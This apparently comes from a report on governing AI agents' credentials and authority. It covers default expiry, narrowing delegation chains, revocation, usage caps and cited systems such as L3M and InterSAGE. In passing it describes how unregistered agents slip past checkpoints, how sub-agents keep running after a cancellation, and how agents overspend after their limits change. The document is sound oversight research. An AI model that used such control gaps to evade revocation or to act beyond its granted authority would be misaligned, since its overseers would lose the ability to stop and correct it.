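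Banerjee would ask "Where is authority being executed right now?" rather than which identities exist. Answering this takes live data from running programs and code pipelines as well as the company's account records. At the retailer, a monitoring system could report at 2:05 a.m. that something was reading suppliers' emails, even if nobody had registered the invoice agent.

Monitoring activity helps with agents that are working, but an idle credential produces no activity to monitor. A system that watched only current activity would have missed most of the SSH keys that Ylonen's team examined, and it could easily miss a job that runs once a year.

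Live data can't show who owns an identity either. Banerjee wants a company to know why each identity exists, who benefits from it, who bears the consequences if it fails, and who can shut it down immediately. Investigators might be able to infer the purpose from a log, but the other answers have to come from people. Banerjee also blames the Internet Archive breach on a failure of ownership and describes the credentials involved as long-lived.

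Even if the retailer keeps no list of short-lived tokens, it still needs an owner for whatever produces them: the invoice agent's configuration, its nightly schedule and any long-lived key.

### Access that ends unless someone renews it

Banerjee also recommends that access expire by default. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows:

1. The finance manager approves the agent for 30 days.
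2. A week before the end date, the system asks the manager whether the team still needs it.
3. If the manager says yes, the agent gets another 30 days.
4. If nobody answers, its credentials stop working and its schedule ends.

When an agent's access expires unless someone renews it, a forgotten agent loses its access without anyone having to remember to revoke it. For example, if access lasts 30 days and the finance manager who renews it resigns without a replacement, the agent stops within 30 days of its last renewal.

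Shorter renewal periods stop forgotten agents sooner but create more work for owners. The table assumes a company with 1,000 agents whose owners spend five minutes on each renewal.

| Access lasts | Renewals per year | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52,000 | 4,300 hours |
| 30 days | 12,200 | 1,000 hours |
| 90 days | 4,100 | 340 hours |
| 365 days | 1,000 | 83 hours |

Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear down reviewers' attention until approval becomes a reflex, and owners who receive too many renewal requests may likewise approve them all without looking. They suggest sending people only the high-risk decisions and testing reviewers with cases they should reject. A company could test owners this way by including a few agents it knows nobody needs in the renewal requests and counting how many the owners renew.

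Work that must run for months is a harder problem. An agent that watches a year-long contract would need about 12 renewals if each lasts 30 days. If its owner has a 1% chance of missing each renewal, the agent has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99^12) of stopping during the year while the company still needs it.

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown by ending an agent's access without deleting its work. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe software they built at Amazon for running agents. When L3M retires an agent, it deletes the agent's permissions but keeps its work and history.

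L3M can also give each agent a budget of calls to the language model, and the agent stops when it has used them up. A busy agent would stop soon, but one that makes ten calls a night would take 100 nights to use a budget of 1,000.

Expiry by default works without a list of agents, but only if the company controls every system that issues them credentials. If the invoice agent has created a permanent API key with an outside supplier, that key will still work after the agent's own access ends. A company has far fewer issuers than agents to track, though it can overlook an issuer too.

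### Refusing agents that can't show their authority

A service can also check each request and refuse any agent that lacks a valid identity or a current grant of authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that this check should happen when an agent calls a tool. An agent may hold a valid credential but lack authority for the specific action it is attempting.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, set out a precise version of this check. Their system, which they developed at Huawei, stores the relationships between people, agents and files as a graph. An agent can open a folder only if it passes two tests:

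- A chain of current delegations connects the agent to a person who may open the folder.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organization to which the folder belongs.

The system admits only agents that belong to both groups:

agents admitted = agents with a valid delegation chain ∩ agents with a session in the right place

An agent that nobody has registered belongs to neither group, so the system refuses it even if the company doesn't know the agent exists.

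Ibrahim and Li proved that, under stated conditions, every agent their system admits has a chain leading back to a person with the same access. They also measured the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, so a minority of checks were much slower. They didn't test the system in a working company or against an attacker.

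The timing of the check matters as well. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary company that authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiations, the manager realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new one. Because the seller is another company, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

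Refusal works only where a service checks requests. Ibrahim and Li's guarantee covers only requests that pass through one of their system's checkpoints. If the retailer's old file server accepts a shared password, an unregistered agent with that password can reach the files without passing a checkpoint. The retailer needs to know which of its systems have no checkpoint, and which of those hold anything important.

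An agent can also pass for a person. Reid and colleagues note that agents and AI-operated browsers make a growing share of the requests to businesses' public customer-service systems. If such an agent uses its owner's ordinary login, a service that demands identification only from agents may let it in.

### Identity products and registries

Several companies now sell or publish parts of this checking system. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts. Microsoft has also published AgentMesh, which was still in public preview when Zou, Guo and colleagues compared it with their own proposal in *InterSAGE* (2026). Based on its documentation, they report that AgentMesh issues cryptographic identities to running programs, checks requests against a company's rules and translates between the protocols that agents use. AGNTCY Identity, an open-source project, provides tools for creating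 and verifying the identities of agents and tool servers.

Payment networks now use a narrower kind of identification. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers. When a cardholder authorizes an agent to buy something, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can recognize that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period.

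A product's launch doesn't show how many agents use it. The best available evidence on adoption is still the Strata-sponsored survey, in which only a minority of respondents had a real-time registry of their agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, had not yet seen an organization deliberately connect agents from several business functions through a shared protocol, so demand for the more ambitious products may still be low.

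Public registries, which let agents find one another, offer weaker assurance. Agents in the AI Village experiment have registered themselves on registries such as Mycelnet. An entry may show that an agent exists without showing that any person has agreed to take responsibility for it.

### Delegation that can only narrow

The next approach limits what an agent can pass on. A sub-agent may receive some or all of its parent's permissions but never more, and its access may not outlast its parent's:

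child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions

child's expiry ≤ parent's expiry

The table applies these rules to the invoice agent on one night. The example is invented and combines features of several designs, including L3M's budget of model calls.

| | Permissions | Expires | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Read orders, read and send supplier email, approve payments | On leaving the job | |
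| Invoice agent | Read orders, read and send supplier email | 6:00 a.m. | 1,000 |
| Search sub-agent | Read supplier email | 3:00 a.m. | 300 |
| Reminder sub-agent | Send supplier email | 6:00 a.m. | 200 |

Suppose the invoice agent asks for the reminder sub-agent to run until 8:00 a.m. with permission to approve payments. The system cuts the time to 6:00 a.m. and refuses the payment permission because the invoice agent doesn't have that permission itself. The finance manager has it but never passed it on.

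The designs handle excessive requests differently. InterSAGE shortens a sub-agent's lifetime to fit its parent's but rejects extra permissions. L3M rejects any request that exceeds the parent's permissions instead of trimming it.

The calls lent to the two sub-agents come out of the invoice agent's own budget, which leaves it with 500. The total is still 1,000 (500 + 300 + 200). If the search sub-agent starts ten more agents, they have to share its 300 calls. The retailer can therefore limit the whole tree's work without knowing how many agents are in it.

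### What happens when the manager withdraws access

At 2:10 a.m. the finance manager notices mistaken reminders and withdraws the invoice agent's authority. The effect depends on the design.

In Ibrahim and Li's system, the manager removes their link to the invoice agent. The next time any of the three agents makes a request, the system finds no chain from that agent to a person with access and refuses the request. The manager doesn't have to know that the sub-agents exist.

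This works only if nobody else had delegated to the invoice agent. If the finance director had also done so, the chain through the director would still be valid, and all three agents could keep working. The manager therefore needs to find out who else has authorized the invoice agent.

Zou and colleagues' design gives each agent a signed identity card. Cancelling the invoice agent's card also invalidates the cards of every agent below it, but a service won't block those agents until it next checks their cards. If the mail system checks only every ten minutes, the sub-agents could keep their access for up to ten minutes after the cancellation.

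L3M goes further and retires the agents themselves. It starts with the deepest sub-agents and works upwards, deleting each one's permissions so that nothing can run under its name again. Because of this order, an interruption doesn't leave any sub-agents without a parent.

Without further controls, an agent that loses access may keep running and spending money on a model. The remedies from Reid and colleagues described earlier are meant for this case. Time limits and caps provide a fallback when a supervising agent has crashed and can't pass a stop signal to its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues report no tests of these controls.

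None of these methods undoes what the agents did before 2:10. Suppliers have already received the reminders, and any API key that a sub-agent created with an outside company is outside the tree. L3M can restore files that its agents changed, but it can't recall information that has left the computer.

### What the designers have proved and tested

L3M has the most evidence behind it. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the code that runs. One proof shows that a sub-agent never starts with permissions that exceed its parent's. Another shows that no agent can grant itself permissions.

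Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs have limits. A person can later give a sub-agent wider permissions than its parent has. The proof about budgets covers a single round of lending, not a whole run with later loans and repayments. Each theorem concerns an individual check, and the developers argue that the checks work together but haven't proved it.

Ibrahim and Li's proof shows that every admitted agent is linked by a chain to a person with access, but not that each sub-agent has less access than its parent. Whoever writes a company's rules still has to define what counts as "less" access.

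Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much useful work the restrictions prevent. They gave agents 37 computer tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.

| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks switched off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line | 41.7% |
| L3M limited to actions that it can undo or has bounded in advance | 27.0% |

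Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the restricted version can do about two-thirds of what L3M can do with a command line. By number of successful attempts, the share is only 53% (18 against 34). Part of the gap between L3M and Claude Code is probably unrelated to permissions, since the developers hadn't yet tuned L3M for performance.

This drawback matters because people tend to avoid controls that get in their way, as McDaniel observed of developers and their keys. An employee whose restricted agent fails at half its tasks may start an unrestricted one without telling anyone.

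The benchmark didn't test whether retiring a parent reliably stops its sub-agents, or whether companies that use L3M forget fewer agents. InterSAGE has had even less testing. Zou and colleagues argue that their design meets its security goals, but they leave formal proofs, speed tests and simulated attacks to later work.

### Agents that deal with other organizations

A chain of delegation is hard to extend beyond one company. In InterSAGE, every sub-agent belongs to the same organization as its parent, so the retailer's invoice agent can't create a sub-agent inside a supplier's systems and has to work with an agent the supplier already runs.

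The two agents check each other's identity cards, then open a session limited to the permissions they share. If the retailer's agent may read invoices and send email, and the supplier's agent may read invoices and check stock, the session allows only reading invoices. Either side can narrow this further under its own rules.

If the finance manager then cancels the invoice agent, the retailer's part of the session ends. The supplier's agent continues, because its authority comes from someone at the supplier. If it has already started a delivery in response to a mistaken request, the retailer has to ask the supplier to stop the delivery.

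InterSAGE also depends on a registry that both companies trust. Zou and colleagues compare it to the authorities that issue website certificates and acknowledge that a break-in there would be catastrophic. Different companies or countries may run separate registries, and there are no rules yet for how these would recognize each other. There is also little reason to join early, since an identity card is of limited use until many other agents check for one.

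Reid and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement for companies that share a platform. Each company would keep signed records of what its own agents did, and a common identity system would let investigators link the records. Incompatible products could make this difficult. If one company builds its agents with Microsoft's tools and another with Amazon's, somebody has to connect the two identity systems, and no institution has clearly taken on that job.

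### Records and limits from outside

The last approach relies on traces that even unregistered agents leave with other parties. A company could combine the provider logs, bills and network scans described earlier, ask each department to claim the agents it recognizes, and suspend any that no one claims.

Bills would be more useful if they showed which agent made each call. Zou and colleagues propose a signed usage record for every call, listing the agent, the model, the amount of text processed and the whole delegation chain. An accountant could then trace a charge from a sub-agent back to the person responsible.

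A company can cap what its agents do without having to identify any of them. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call outside services, and how much computing they can use. These limits still apply to sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops.

A spending cap works much better against rapid growth than against one forgotten agent. Suppose the retailer caps its spending on agents at $50 a day, and a forgotten agent costs 40 cents a night. Even 100 such agents would cost only $40 a night and never reach the cap. But if one agent became two and the number kept doubling every day, there would be 128 after a week. They would cost $51.20 a night, so the cap would stop further spending.

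It would also stop agents that the retailer needs, unless each team has its own limit. Separate limits also show which team's agents are multiplying.

Caps also address a weakness in checks on individual requests. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found two main problems unsolved: enforcing rules while agents work, and limiting the combined effect of individually permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 could issue a thousand of them and pass the check each time. A daily limit on total refunds would stop it much sooner, but the company has to think of that limit in advance.

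Reid and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" for platforms that host agents from many organizations, which would slow or pause activity when many agents act in unison. This depends on a platform operator, which the open internet doesn't have. The operator would need data about the agents' combined behaviour, but not a description of each agent.

Provider logs and spending caps don't cover an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware. If that hardware is on the company's network, staff can scan for it or block its connections, but they can't do either if it is in an employee's home.

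Services can still refuse access to such an agent, because running its own model doesn't give it access to anyone else's systems. It needs a credential to read the retailer's email, and the mail system can also require a valid delegation chain. An agent that uses only local files, or services that accept a shared password, would avoid that check. Delegation rules and default expiry wouldn't constrain it either, unless its owner had installed software that enforces them. L3M is open source, so the owner could install it for free, but an owner who has forgotten the agent won't do so.
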